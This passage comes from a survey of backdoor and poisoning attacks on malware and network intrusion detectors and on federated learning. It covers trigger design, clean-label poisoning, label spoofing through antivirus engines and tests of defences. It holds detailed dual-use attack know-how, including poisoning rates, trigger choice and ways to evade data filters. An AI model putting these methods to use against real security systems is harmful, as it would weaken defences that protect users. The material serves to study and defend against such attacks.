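| Black-box, also constrained | Can only query the model | 44.6% | 55.4 |
| Transfer and constrained | Both limits | 54.5% | 45.5 |
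| Transfer, constrained and limited data | All three limits, with a combined trigger | about 89% | about 11 |

The constrained attacker appears to do worse than the black-box attacker, despite knowing more. But Severi's team describes the black-box attack as slightly weaker, so the 55.8% probably reflects a poor run for the attacker. That figure comes from the run used to test defences.

The attacker in the last row most resembles a real outsider, and that attack mostly failed. Quadrupling the poisoning rate to 4%, or 24,000 files, reduced accuracy on triggered malware to about 60%. The attack was weak partly because the combined trigger sacrifices some strength to be harder to detect. If 4.5% of uploads reach the training set with the right label, as in the first section's hypothetical example, placing 24,000 files would take about 533,000 uploads.

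All of these attackers also know every feature the detector uses. The team lists this as a limitation, and it is serious because hiding features was the best protection in the StingRay tests.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less effective. With an independent trigger of 16 features, EmberNN detected 21% of triggered malware after 3,000 poisoned files, 37% after 6,000 and 54% after 12,000. The team does not explain why detection rose. With a combined trigger, EmberNN detected about 11% in all three cases.

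### From 2,351 features to 17

Most of EMBER's features are hard to set on purpose because they are hashed. Feature hashing assigns items such as the names of imported functions to a fixed number of buckets and records totals for each bucket. An attacker cannot easily work out what change to a file would produce a given total. The team dropped the hashed features, which left 35. Some of those depend on each other, since adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. The team then removed features that several others affect, which left 17.

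This restriction raised accuracy on triggered malware from almost nothing to around half, a larger loss of effectiveness for the attack than the slight one Severi's team describes. But the attacker could compensate with more files. At a 2% poisoning rate, or 12,000 files, the restricted attack on LightGBM was about as effective as the unrestricted one at 1%.

The team also built a tool that writes a trigger into real Windows programs and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files. With the LightGBM trigger, the tool failed on 25 of the harmless files, and the other 75 still behaved harmlessly in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing programs. Most of the tool's failures in the experiment occurred because the file was already larger than the size the trigger required. Of the malicious files, 93 behaved maliciously before the change, and 47 took the trigger and still did so afterward.

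If an attacker can use 47% of their existing malware and the poisoned detector misses 44% of that, about 21% of the malware would work and evade detection. The attacker could raise that share by writing new malware to fit the trigger.

The harmless files also had to keep their labels. The team scanned them with two antivirus products, ESET and Norton, and the trigger did not cause either product to flag any of them. This result favours the attacker, but the test is weak because VirusTotal runs about 70 engines, and a single detection disqualifies a benign file under the EMBER2024 rule. When the StingRay team submitted its crafted Android apps to VirusTotal, between 54% and 89% kept their benign label, depending on how they are counted.

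The method also worked on other file types. On a set of 10,000 PDF files, a poisoning rate of 1.5% reduced average accuracy on triggered malware to 21%. On Drebin, the Android detector that StingRay attacked, a rate of 2% reduced that accuracy to 43%, although the attacker could only add permissions and hardware requirements to an app.

### What it costs to filter out the poison

Severi's team tested three ways of cleaning the training data. Isolation Forest flags files that are easy to separate from the rest. Spectral signatures scores files along the main direction in which the data varies and removes the highest-scoring 15%. HDBSCAN groups files into dense clusters, on the theory that files sharing a trigger will sit close together. The table shows the results for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 changeable features.

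| Trigger | Defence | Poisoned files removed | Clean benign files removed | Accuracy on triggered malware, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 55.8%, 99.2% |
| Independent | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 55.8%, 66.8% |
| Independent | HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 55.8%, 70.6% |
| Combined | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.2%, 83.7% |
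| Combined | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83.2%, 79.3% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83.2%, 84.3% |

When the team limited Isolation Forest to the 32 most important features, it stopped the independent trigger completely, but the defender lost about 4% of its clean benign files. On the full feature set, Isolation Forest found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

HDBSCAN discarded between 31% and 38% of the clean benign files. A vendor using it would lose these files even if nobody was attacking. Isolation Forest removes unusual files, which could lead to more false alarms on rare harmless programs. The team did not report false alarm rates after cleaning.

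None of the defences dealt with the combined trigger, but with 17 features and a 1% poisoning rate, LightGBM still caught 83% of the malware that carried it. A realistic attacker in 2020 had to choose between a fairly strong backdoor that a filter could remove and a stealthy one that usually failed.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attackers can avoid this choice. It re-tested the attack on LightGBM with two newer datasets, the 2018 edition of EMBER and the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. It compared an attacker who poisons random benign files with one who picks benign files that resemble malware. Files that resemble malware lie close to the boundary between the classes, so the model has less other evidence for classifying them and relies more on the trigger.

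The table gives the share of triggered malware that got past the detector at a 1% poisoning rate, so here a high figure means a successful attack. The last row is for a new trigger, chosen by favouring values that give the model little evidence but occur together in real files.

| Trigger | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files | Poison removed by Isolation Forest (2024, malware-like) |
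|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 69.7% | 98.9% | 15.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Combined | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| New | 28.8% | 79.3% | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |

With random files, the attack was far weaker on the 2024 data. With malware-like files, it worked almost every time, and the new trigger was also reasonably stealthy. Results varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation over three runs was between 6 and 15 percentage points for the independent and combined triggers on the 2018 data with random files.

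Utomo and colleagues changed only lists of numbers and did not build any programs, which leaves a practical doubt about their best results. Harmless programs that resemble malware are presumably the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and one detection can be enough to keep a file out of the benign half.

### Hiding a single malicious file

*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) tests a simpler trigger. A Windows program consists of named blocks called sections, and adding extra ones doesn't affect how it runs. The attacker adds the same three sections to one malicious file and to the benign files that most resemble it, then supplies the benign ones as training data.

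The team's main argument for hiding a single file is that vendors can easily check whole families. In its tests, an attack on a whole family at a 1% poisoning rate cut LightGBM's average detection of that family from 95% to 47%. A vendor that re-tests 20 known samples of each family after every update would notice the drop. This check caught 99.2% of the family attacks on LightGBM and almost none of the single-file attacks.

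This attack needs far more poisoned files than Severi's, which used 6,000. Across 23,400 trials on EMBER, completely hiding the chosen file took an average poisoning rate of 8.7% against LightGBM (about 52,000 files) and 7.5% against a neural network (about 45,000). Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than one percentage point.

Shapira and colleagues criticise Severi's attack for assuming that attackers can adjust features freely and for working on only about half of the files. The second criticism is fair, at least for malware. On the first, they write that Severi's attack was far less effective under real-world constraints, and they report that their own did 16% better in that setting at a 4% poisoning rate. Their evidence from real files is limited. They added the sections to several copies of the WannaCry ransomware, and a detector trained with 8% poison missed those copies. But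 EMBER contains only features and file hashes, so they presumably altered the benign training files' feature values, not the files themselves.

It is also unclear how selective the attack is. The team showed that the poisoned detector still caught malware that lacked the trigger, which is true of any good backdoor, but did not report whether the detector would catch a different malicious file with the same three sections.

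The team estimates that a real attack would need "a few million" files, but gives no calculation. The figure is plausible for a large vendor, since 7.5% of a training set of 40 million files is 3 million. At the 4.5% yield used earlier, placing 3 million files would take about 67 million uploads, more than two months' worth of the new files VirusTotal was receiving in late 2021. The team suggests using many different programs and spreading the uploads over a large botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but the attack would still be hard to hide.

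The team therefore proposes a second route. The attacker hides the trigger in code, ideally a fix for a newly discovered vulnerability, and contributes it to a public library that many programs use. When developers update the library, their programs acquire the trigger, and other people upload those programs to VirusTotal. Grouping uploads by submitter would reveal nothing, because the attacker doesn't need to upload anything and the files are real products from many unrelated companies.

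This proposal is a clever answer to the problem of volume, but the team did not build such a library or show that a code contribution would add the same three sections to every program that uses it. The attacker would also lose control over which files carry the trigger. In the team's tests, poisoning random benign files still worked, but less well than poisoning similar ones. Malware authors use public libraries too, so the trigger might also appear in malicious training files, which would weaken its association with harmless software.

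### Protecting only one's own malware

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) base *Jigsaw Puzzle* on the observation that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. Most attackers therefore don't need a backdoor that lets all malware through, and a narrower one should change the model less and so be harder to find.

Let T be the attacker's malware, R all other malware and B benign software. The trigger m should make the poisoned detector f* behave as follows:

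- f*(T + m) = benign
- f*(R + m) = malicious
- f*(B + m) = benign

Malware from one author tends to share certain traits. The attacker searches for a trigger that changes the detector's verdict only when it appears together with those traits, alternating between improving the trigger and retraining a local model on it. As in Severi's attack, all the poisoned files are harmless programs, correctly labelled.

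The experiments used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. An app counted as benign if no VirusTotal engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. The team trained a neural network on two thirds of the apps and poisoned only 0.1% of them, about 100 apps, which is far fewer than in the Windows experiments.

Across ten families, the trigger got 74% to 98% of the attacker's malware past the detector. It also got 9% to 66% of other malware through when that malware carried the trigger. The backdoor was least selective for families that share many features with the rest. The detector's performance on ordinary apps hardly changed.

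The attack could still work when the attacker had incomplete knowledge. With 10% of the training data, the success rate was 95% for one malware family, 75% for another and 49% for a third. With all the data but a surrogate model of a different size from the detector, the rate was at least 90% for all three. It was also at least 88% when the detector was trained on about two thirds of the family's samples, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malware. However, the team split the apps at random, so the training and test apps came from the same period. A real attacker has to protect malware released after the vendor has trained the model, when the family and other software may have changed.

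Yang and colleagues measured stealth with MNTD, a defence that inspects a finished model instead of its training data. The defender trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell them apart. The usual measure of its performance is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

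On the same Android data, MNTD detected an ordinary backdoor with an AUC of 0.960 but scored at most 0.557 against the selective backdoor, little better than guessing. It detected Severi's combined trigger with an AUC of 0.919, but that result is not directly comparable. Severi's trigger was planted in a Windows detector with a poisoning rate of 4%, while the selective backdoor used a rate of 0.1% to 0.2%.

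Part of that gap may come from how the team set up the defence. For the ordinary backdoor, MNTD was trained on triggers made from the features most typical of benign apps, as the real trigger was. For the selective one, it had to be trained on triggers drawn from all 10,000 features. But even when the team later gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features that an attacker could add to real apps, it still failed to find the backdoor reliably, with an AUC no higher than 0.556.

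Those 2,171 features come from code fragments that the team extracted from benign apps, which took 144 hours but only needs to be done once. Inserting a fragment often changes other features as well, and the team included these side effects in its tests. The success rate on the attacker's malware was 93%, 79% and 92% for the three families, close to the results without this restriction.

A selective backdoor that needs about 100 files is more worrying than one that needs 6,000, but it is useful to fewer attackers. Someone who wanted to sell access to a backdoor, for example, would need one that works for other people's malware.

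### Do vendors train on harmless files from open feeds?

All these attacks add the trigger to harmless programs. The papers all assume that vendors collect such programs from public sources, although some training sets use VirusTotal only for their malicious programs.

For research datasets, the assumption is often correct. According to Joyce and colleagues, the benign files in EMBER2024 are programs that somebody had just uploaded to VirusTotal for the first time, so an attacker could have uploaded files intended for the dataset. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of more robust malware detectors, used two datasets. One came from two weeks of VirusTotal's live feed, with files labelled benign if no engine flagged them. For the other, the researchers found no public collection of benign programs, so they extracted programs from a virtual machine and assumed that they were harmless, which means an attacker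 could not have reached that dataset by uploading files.

The original EMBER dataset, which Severi's team attacked, is a less certain case. Anderson and Roth (2018) write that its benign files were available on VirusTotal and had no detections, but this does not establish where the files originally came from. Anderson and Roth, who both worked at the security company Endgame, also note that companies can buy benign files in bulk from services like VirusTotal for internal use. This is evidence that the practice was possible and known in the industry, but not that Endgame or any other vendor relied on it.

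A detector trained without varied harmless files can raise many false alarms. The harmless files used to train an earlier detector from Adobe were largely Windows' own programs, and critics suggested that it had learned to recognise Windows programs rather than harmless ones. It produced a very large number of false alarms on EMBER's test files. A small vendor therefore has a good reason to buy from an open feed.

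A large vendor can also collect files from its customers' machines. Joyce's team writes that large companies collect malware this way and through their own infrastructure, but does not say where those companies get benign files. Harang and Rudd list several sources for the labels in their industry dataset, but labels and files can come from different places. None of these publications reports what share of a commercial detector's benign training files comes from open feeds.

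The share of benign training files that comes from open feeds could determine how visible an attack is. If a vendor took 10% of its 300,000 benign files from an open feed, Severi's 6,000 poisoned files would make up a fifth of the 30,000 files from that feed, compared with 2% if all the benign files came from there. The attack in *Jigsaw Puzzle* would be much less conspicuous. If a tenth of the 90,000 benign training apps came from an open feed, its 100 or so poisoned apps would make up about 1% of the apps from that feed.

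An attacker might also reach a vendor that avoids open feeds. The attacker could give away a useful program that contains the trigger and wait for the vendor's customers to install it, or use a shared library to put the trigger into software they already have. The vendor would then collect the files from its own telemetry and correctly label them benign. Neither Severi's team nor Shapira's tested how many customers would have to install such software before a vendor trained on it.

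## Network traffic and jointly trained detectors, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a malware detector supplies complete files as training data. A network traffic detector usually trains on summaries of traffic instead, and one summary can mix the attacker's connections with other people's.

### Adding traffic to somebody else's record

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) adapted the 2020 attack on malware detectors to network flow data in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*. Their detectors use logs from Zeek, a popular network monitoring program that writes one line per connection. Each line lists the connection's addresses, ports, protocol, start time and duration, the packets and bytes sent in each direction, and how the connection ended. The detectors group these lines by internal computer, destination port and 30-second window. Each group becomes one training record,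 with features such as the number of connections per protocol and the sum, minimum and maximum of their packets, bytes and durations. Two more features count the external addresses and destination ports in the computer's traffic during that window.

A trigger that looks ideal in feature space may be impossible to send, because an attacker can add connections to a group but cannot remove or edit the ones already there. Counts, sums and maximums can therefore only rise, and minimums can only fall. Suppose a record covers four connections of 10, 12, 15 and 40 packets, for a sum of 77, a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 40. If the attacker adds a connection of 60 packets, the count becomes 5, the sum 137 and the maximum 60. The byte totals and the total duration change too, and the number of external addresses may as well. No added connection could lower the maximum to 30, so a trigger that requires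 that value could not be sent.

Severi's team dealt with this by copying real traffic. The attacker picks the eight features that matter most to the detector and sets a high target value for each, normally the 95th percentile in the malware's traffic. The attacker then finds the malicious record closest to those targets and copies an unbroken run of connections from it to use as the trigger. The trigger's values are compatible with each other because they come from real connections.

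The attacker needs some labelled traffic similar to the defender's. In the main test it had 15% of the traffic from one of the three recording periods, and the defender did not train on any of that 15%. Choosing features with SHAP, as in the 2020 attack, also takes many queries to the defender's model. The attacker can instead train a decision tree on its own data and see which features the tree relies on. On average this surrogate worked better than SHAP in the main test, so the attacker did not need access to the defender's model. The attacker still needs to know how the defender turns connections into features.

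The main dataset, CTU-13, records about 9 million connections on a university network, some of them from a botnet called Neris. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the trigger got up to 70% of malicious test records past a detector built from decision trees, and at 1% it got 95% past. The attack was somewhat less effective against a neural network, with a success rate of about 70% for the full trigger and 40% for a shortened one. Results varied a lot between runs, and longer triggers tended to work better.

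Poisoning lowered the models' F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, by less than 0.037 on average. Severi and colleagues call this minimal, but the clean models scored 0.93 to 0.96, so a defender who tracked the score closely might notice a drop close to 0.037.

The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of model. In one test the defender ran blocks of 100 connections through an autoencoder, a neural network that learns its own compressed description of the traffic. The trigger took up half of each poisoned block, yet only 6.6% of attacks succeeded at a 1% poisoning rate and 63% at 10%. The attack was designed for simple statistics, so a trigger built for learned features might succeed more often.

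The team saw similar trends on a second botnet dataset and in a task in which an employer tries to spot banned applications and the attacker disguises video traffic as chat or file transfers. The chat dataset was so small that 0.1% of it was a single record.

### Where the attacker has to be

Each record belongs to one internal computer, so the trigger connections have to involve that computer. Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker runs software that makes them. One machine might be enough. In a training set of a million records, a poisoning rate of 0.1% means 1,000 poisoned records, which a machine producing one every 30 seconds would generate in 8 hours and 20 minutes.

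An outsider could try connecting to an internal server that accepts traffic from the internet, since those connections would also appear in the server's records. But the outsider would not control how much the server sends back, a firewall may block most ports, and raising the count of external addresses would require connecting from many of them. The team did not test this.

The attacker also has to be on the network twice, first while the defender collects training data and later when the malware has to evade detection. An attacker who already has an undetected foothold might still want the backdoor, because stealing data or spreading to other machines creates more suspicious traffic than waiting.

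The poisoned records in this "clean-label" attack keep their benign labels in the experiment, but they might not in practice, because the trigger consists of connections copied from malware. An analyst who discovered the infected machine, or an existing rule that matched the connections, would label those records malicious, and the detector would then learn to associate the trigger with malicious traffic. The team found that Isolation Forest mostly failed to flag the poisoned records as anomalies, but did not test what label a real labelling source would give them.

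### What 2% and 0.001% mean

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) inserts the trigger one step earlier, into the raw packets. The attacker supplies only harmless traffic from a device it controls, with correct labels, and the defender gets its examples of attack traffic from trusted sources. The attacker knows which features the detector uses but not what kind of model it is. The trigger is a burst of extra packets, which shifts the running averages the detector keeps for each sender. Later the attacker adds the same burst to malicious traffic.

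They suggest that the poisoned data would reach the defender through third-party or public datasets. This fits their method, because the program that inserts the burst works on a finished recording. It reads ahead to find when the next packet arrives, and it writes both the packets and the replies to them. A person who publishes a dataset can easily do this. Someone sending live traffic would have to guess the timing and would need a machine at the other end that sent the right replies.

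The abstract mentions a poisoning rate of 1% or less, but the main results use 2%. At that rate the trigger hid 78% to 98% of four kinds of attack on an industrial control system. On household devices it hid 92% of one attack type and 39% of traffic from the Mirai botnet. Chathoth and Lee compare this with label flipping, which required flipping 15% to 80% of the training labels to succeed completely. The comparison overstates the backdoor's advantage, because label flipping without a trigger has to change how the detector classifies all attack traffic, not just traffic that carries the trigger.

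These are percentages of packets. The detector that distinguishes several household attacks drew on three datasets, two of which contributed 1.6 million packets each, and 80% of the data went into training. A rate of 2% is therefore at least 51,000 packets, which a device sending 100 packets a second could produce in under nine minutes. Those packets could belong to a few flows or to tens of thousands, since a flow can contain any number of packets.

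*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports effective backdoors at a much lower poisoning rate of 0.001%, or ten flows per million. The experiments used a neural network and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow.

That rate was enough only for some triggers. For password-guessing attacks, the backdoor worked 28% of the time at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and every time at 0.005%. Triggers based on timing, such as the total time between packets, worked best at very low rates. Even 0.005% is only 50 flows per million, so the finding matters if the rest of the threat model is realistic.

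Spelter and colleagues describe an attacker with limited control over the training data and no access to the model's internals. They do not specify who delivers the poisoned flows or whether the flows keep their original labels. If the flows were attacks relabelled as harmless, that would help explain why so few were enough, since wrong labels make a backdoor easier to plant.

They also change feature values directly. A flow of 10 packets that lasts 2 seconds has a rate of 5 packets per second. If an attacker stretches it to 100 seconds, the rate falls to 0.1. Real traffic cannot produce a record with 10 packets, a duration of 100 seconds and a rate of 5, so only someone who can edit the dataset could add one. An attacker who has to send real traffic would probably need different triggers, and perhaps more flows.

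| | Severi and colleagues | Chathoth and Lee | Spelter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training record | A computer's connections on one port in 30 seconds | One packet, with running statistics | One flow |
| What the attacker does | Adds connections | Adds packets | Changes feature values |
| Labels | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not specified |
| Who could deliver the data | Someone who controls a machine on the monitored network | Someone who supplies a recording | Someone who can edit the dataset |
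| Poisoning rate | 0.1%, or 1,000 records per million | 2%, or 20,000 packets per million | 0.001%, or 10 flows per million |
| Success at that rate | Up to 70% | 39% to 98%, depending on the attack | 28% for password guessing, higher for some other triggers |

Spelter's team also tested a repair in which the defender disables the neurons that react most to the trigger, then briefly retrains the model on clean data. This cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning rates, but at the fifth, 0.005%, it remained at 26%. The defender must first identify the trigger, which the team does by comparing the model with a second one trained on a small set of trusted data.

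### Hacked devices in a jointly trained detector

Federated learning lets organisations train a detector together without sharing their traffic. In each round, the server usually takes a weighted average of the models that the partners return. If partner i has nᵢ of the n training records and returns the model Wᵢ, the new shared model is

G = (n₁W₁ + n₂W₂ + … ) / n

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, attacked a jointly trained detector for smart-home devices. Each home has a security gateway, a router that learns what normal traffic looks like for each type of device. The attacker controls devices such as cameras in some of the homes, but no gateways, and the devices mix small amounts of malware traffic into their normal traffic. No one labels this data. The gateway treats traffic as normal unless it has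 flagged it, as did the anomaly detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied.

The team used traffic from 46 devices and from the Mirai botnet. In one experiment, 100 gateways had about 3,000 packets each, and 20 of them had a hacked device. Malicious traffic amounted to 35% of the normal traffic in those 20 homes, or about 21,000 packets, which was 6.5% of all the training data. The shared model accepted all of the attacker's malicious traffic and still recognised all the normal traffic. The attack did not fully succeed when 5% or fewer of the gateways were affected.

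The existing detector flagged malware traffic once it reached, on average, 36.7% of normal traffic, which limits how much an attacker can send. Some gateways would probably have flagged it at 35%. A server that checks for unusual models lowers the limit further. In a test with 25 affected gateways out of 100, the server sorted the models into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removed the poisoned models when malware traffic was 30% of normal traffic. At 20%, the poisoned models were not removed, and the backdoor worked every time after three rounds of training. Limiting the size of each update and adding random noise did not stop the attack either, and the strongest noise made the model misclassify 5.8% of normal traffic.

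The attacker can also choose how many homes to spread the malicious traffic across. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) gives the share of affected homes as about r/γ, where r is attack traffic's share of all the data and γ is its share of the data in each affected home. If r is 5%, then 25% of homes are affected at γ = 20%, but only about 6% at γ = 80%. Concentrating the traffic in fewer homes requires fewer hacked devices but is much easier to notice.

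Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows exactly how the system works and has hacked the same type of device in many homes. A botnet that targets one popular camera model could plausibly do that. But it would have to infect the cameras without raising an alarm before it could start to retrain the detector.

### What a dishonest partner can do

A partner has much more power than a hacked camera, because it controls its data, its labels and the update it sends. Suppose ten equally weighted partners send updates for one number in the model, and nine honest partners each send +1. If the tenth sends −19, the average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, which reverses the change the other nine wanted. An attacker who wants the average of n updates to be v sends nv − S, where S is its estimate of the sum of the other updates. Mislabelled data alone would be unlikely to produce such an extreme update.

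Studies in which a partner only flips labels often find little damage. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulated three partners who each trained 100 decision trees and then pooled them, so that all 300 trees vote on each flow. One partner flipped up to 60% of its labels. The accuracy of its own trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the pooled detector's accuracy never fell by more than 0.02 percentage points.

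This result comes from a single run on an easy dataset, and it depends on the honest trees agreeing. If one partner submitted 100 trees built to classify a new attack as harmless, only 51 of the 200 honest trees would have to make the same mistake for a majority. Muallem's team suggests that the server could detect a dishonest partner by testing each partner's trees on shared data. That would catch crude label flipping but not a well-made backdoor, because the backdoored trees would be accurate on all data without the trigger.

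*Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025) also found that label flipping barely affected the shared model and was easy to detect, while altering feature values was harder to notice. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel examined label flipping more systematically in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025). The effects ranged from severe to slight, depending on the training settings and the dataset, so defenders should be wary of relying on one reassuring experiment. Label flipping was also difficult to defend against when partners had different kinds of traffic.

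### The rule that combines the updates

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) tested partners that use all three powers. They simulated ten oilfield sites with different mixes of traffic from a public dataset, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The detector sorts flows into 15 classes, one for normal traffic and 14 for types of attack. They scored it by macro-F1, the average F1 score across the 15 classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

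They compared several ways of combining updates:

- Plain averaging uses every update as it is.
- A trimmed mean takes each number in the model separately, discards the three highest and three lowest values that the sites sent, and averages the other four.
- Multi-Krum keeps only the updates that lie closest to other updates.
- PVBRF-ID, the team's own method, compares the size and direction of each update with one that the servers compute from 1,500 trusted records. In the version below, it also shrinks any update that is larger than the trusted one.

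In the label-flip attack, dishonest sites mislabel their data. In the sign-flip attack, they reverse the sign of their honest update and multiply it by four. The adaptive attacker knows PVBRF-ID's limits and sends the most harmful update that stays within them.

| Macro-F1 | No attack | Label flip, 2 of 10 sites | Sign flip, 2 of 10 | Adaptive, 2 of 10 | Adaptive, 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
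| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.673 | 0.091 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.677 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| PVBRF-ID with shrinking | 0.697 | not tested | 0.688 | 0.665 | 0.641 |

With plain averaging, two sites that mislabelled their data lowered the score by 0.033, but the same two sites made the detector nearly useless when they tampered with their updates. Sites that trained alone scored 0.536 on average, which was better than joint training with plain averaging under the sign-flip and adaptive attacks. Scores under the other three rules stayed above 0.536 in every test.

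Limits on update size explain part of the difference. PVBRF-ID rejects any update more than 3.5 times as long as the trusted one. If all ten sites pass, three dishonest ones can move the average by up to 3 × 3.5 / 10 = 1.05 times the length of the trusted update, which could cancel a round of honest training. Shrinking every update to the trusted length reduces this maximum to 0.3 times. The shrinking raised the score against three adaptive attackers from 0.571 to 0.641.

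Multi-Krum has the best results in the table, but the adaptive attacker was designed to beat PVBRF-ID. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add attacks designed against the other rules. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were also configured for three dishonest sites, the largest number in any test.

The defences ranked differently against backdoors. Two dishonest sites added a trigger to half of their attack traffic and labelled it normal. With plain averaging, the trigger hid attacks 100% of the time, while macro-F1 fell only from 0.706 to 0.693. PVBRF-ID did not stop the backdoor because the poisoned updates were small and pointed in roughly the right direction. Multi-Krum blocked it in some runs and failed completely in others. The trimmed mean did best, limiting the backdoor's success rate to 5%. When the attackers tripled the size of their updates to strengthen the backdoor,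 multi-Krum stopped it almost every time, so the attack with smaller updates was more dangerous.

These defences can also shut out honest partners. Multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the sites with the most typical traffic but only 40.7% from those with the least typical. Sites with unusual traffic are the most likely to have seen rare attacks, and learning to detect such attacks is a main reason to train together. At one site, for example, joint training raised the share of password attacks detected from 38% to 61%.

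Using the previous round's average as the reference removes the need for trusted data, but it performed worse. Two adaptive attackers gradually pulled the average towards their own updates, until the servers rejected 85% of honest updates and the score fell to 0.012. The moving centre in Kloft and Laskov's detector had a similar weakness.

Aljumaily's team could estimate each site's mix of attacks fairly accurately from its updates, so partners may also want to keep their individual updates private. But the trimmed mean and multi-Krum have to read every update. PVBRF-ID avoids this conflict by splitting each update between two servers, which works only if the servers do not collude. It also needs about 19 times as much communication as plain averaging.

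Whether 20% or 30% is a realistic share of dishonest partners depends on who the partners are. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that many attacks assume 20% to 50%, although hacking that many devices is expensive. They add that a server with many devices usually picks a few at random each round, so an attacker cannot count on taking part. Their objection applies to smart homes, where 20% could mean thousands of gateways. It has less force for a small group of companies that all take part in every round, because one compromised company is 10% of a group of ten and 33% of a group of three.

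Chen and colleagues also list 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. Most rely on simple averaging, and only three offer a rule designed to resist poisoned updates. A group of companies that chose one of the other 11 and kept its default settings would probably be using simple averaging, which did worst in the oilfield tests.

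## Attackers who influence the labels, since 2025

Someone who uploads files to a scanning platform cannot choose their labels, unlike a dishonest partner in joint training. Severi's team assumed in 2020 that such an attacker could not influence the labels either. Two research groups have since tested an attacker who can, by altering a file so that antivirus engines mislabel it. The printer files of 2013 misled a signature generator this way, and the new experiments target trained detectors.

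### A wrong label from a trusted source

Lan and colleagues named the technique label spoofing in *Trust Under Siege*, which they released as a preprint in 2025 and published in a journal in March 2026. Suppose an attacker turns a file z into an altered version z′. Let φ(z′) be its features, y(z′) the label that a careful analyst would give it, and A(z′) the label that the antivirus engines produce. Label spoofing then differs from the older kinds of poisoning as follows:

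- In clean-label poisoning, A(z′) = y(z′). The label is correct, and the damage comes from the features.
- In label flipping, z′ = z. The attacker leaves the file alone and overwrites its label directly.
- In label spoofing, A(z′) ≠ y(z′) and φ(z′) ≈ φ(z). The attacker changes only the file, and the engines supply the wrong label.

The condition on the features makes the attack useful. The detector trains on a sample that looks almost identical to the original file but has the opposite label, so it learns the wrong verdict for the original. An attacker who wants a detector to block a competitor's app therefore doesn't need to alter the copies on customers' phones.

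Both conditions can hold at once because an engine may flag a file for one short pattern it recognises, while a detector's features usually summarise all or large parts of the file.

An engine that reports a known malicious file in a harmless app is arguably right, even if the app never uses the file. Lan's team acknowledges this ambiguity. But a detector that cannot see the added file will learn to associate the malicious label with the rest of the app.

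### Harmless apps that engines call malware

Lan's team built AndroVenom, a method for getting harmless Android apps labelled as malware. It adds a small file that the app never runs but that many engines already recognise as malicious. AndroVenom hides this file among the app's resource files, such as images and screen layouts, where the engines find it. Common research detectors read an app's code and its list of permissions but skip its resource files, so the features they extract from the altered app are identical to those of the original.

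This worked for all three feature extractors in the study: Drebin, MaMaDroid (which summarises sequences of function calls) and MalScan (which analyses the network of calls between functions). The attacker has to know that the defender's extractor has this blind spot, and not all extractors do. Joyce and colleagues describe Android features in EMBER2024 that count bytes and text strings across the whole file. The added file would change those counts, though probably only a little, since AndroVenom increased the size of a typical app by about 1.4%.

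To test how altered apps would be labeled, Lan's team uploaded 160 of them to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. (The paper's introduction gives the average as 20, but the experiment found 13.) The engines also assigned each app to the same malware family as the added file, so an attacker can influence the family label too.

In a much larger control experiment, the team unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything malicious, then uploaded them all. No engine flagged any of them, which is strong evidence that the added file caused the detections. The team kept the number of altered apps small to avoid contaminating other people's datasets, and VirusTotal deleted the altered apps on request.

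### What 328 apps and five apps did

The team simulated the poisoning itself, using about 41,000 apps, roughly half of them malicious. It trained on 80% of them and repeated each test with ten random splits. Because AndroVenom leaves the features unchanged, for the availability test the team only had to relabel harmless apps already in the training set. A real attacker would add altered copies, and the originals might stay in the benign half with the correct label, so the simulation may overstate the damage somewhat.

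In the availability attack, 328 apps had the wrong label, a poisoning rate of 1%. In the targeted attack, the team added five altered copies of TikTok, or 0.015% of the training set, to make the detector flag the real TikTok. These copies differed slightly from each other in code that never runs.

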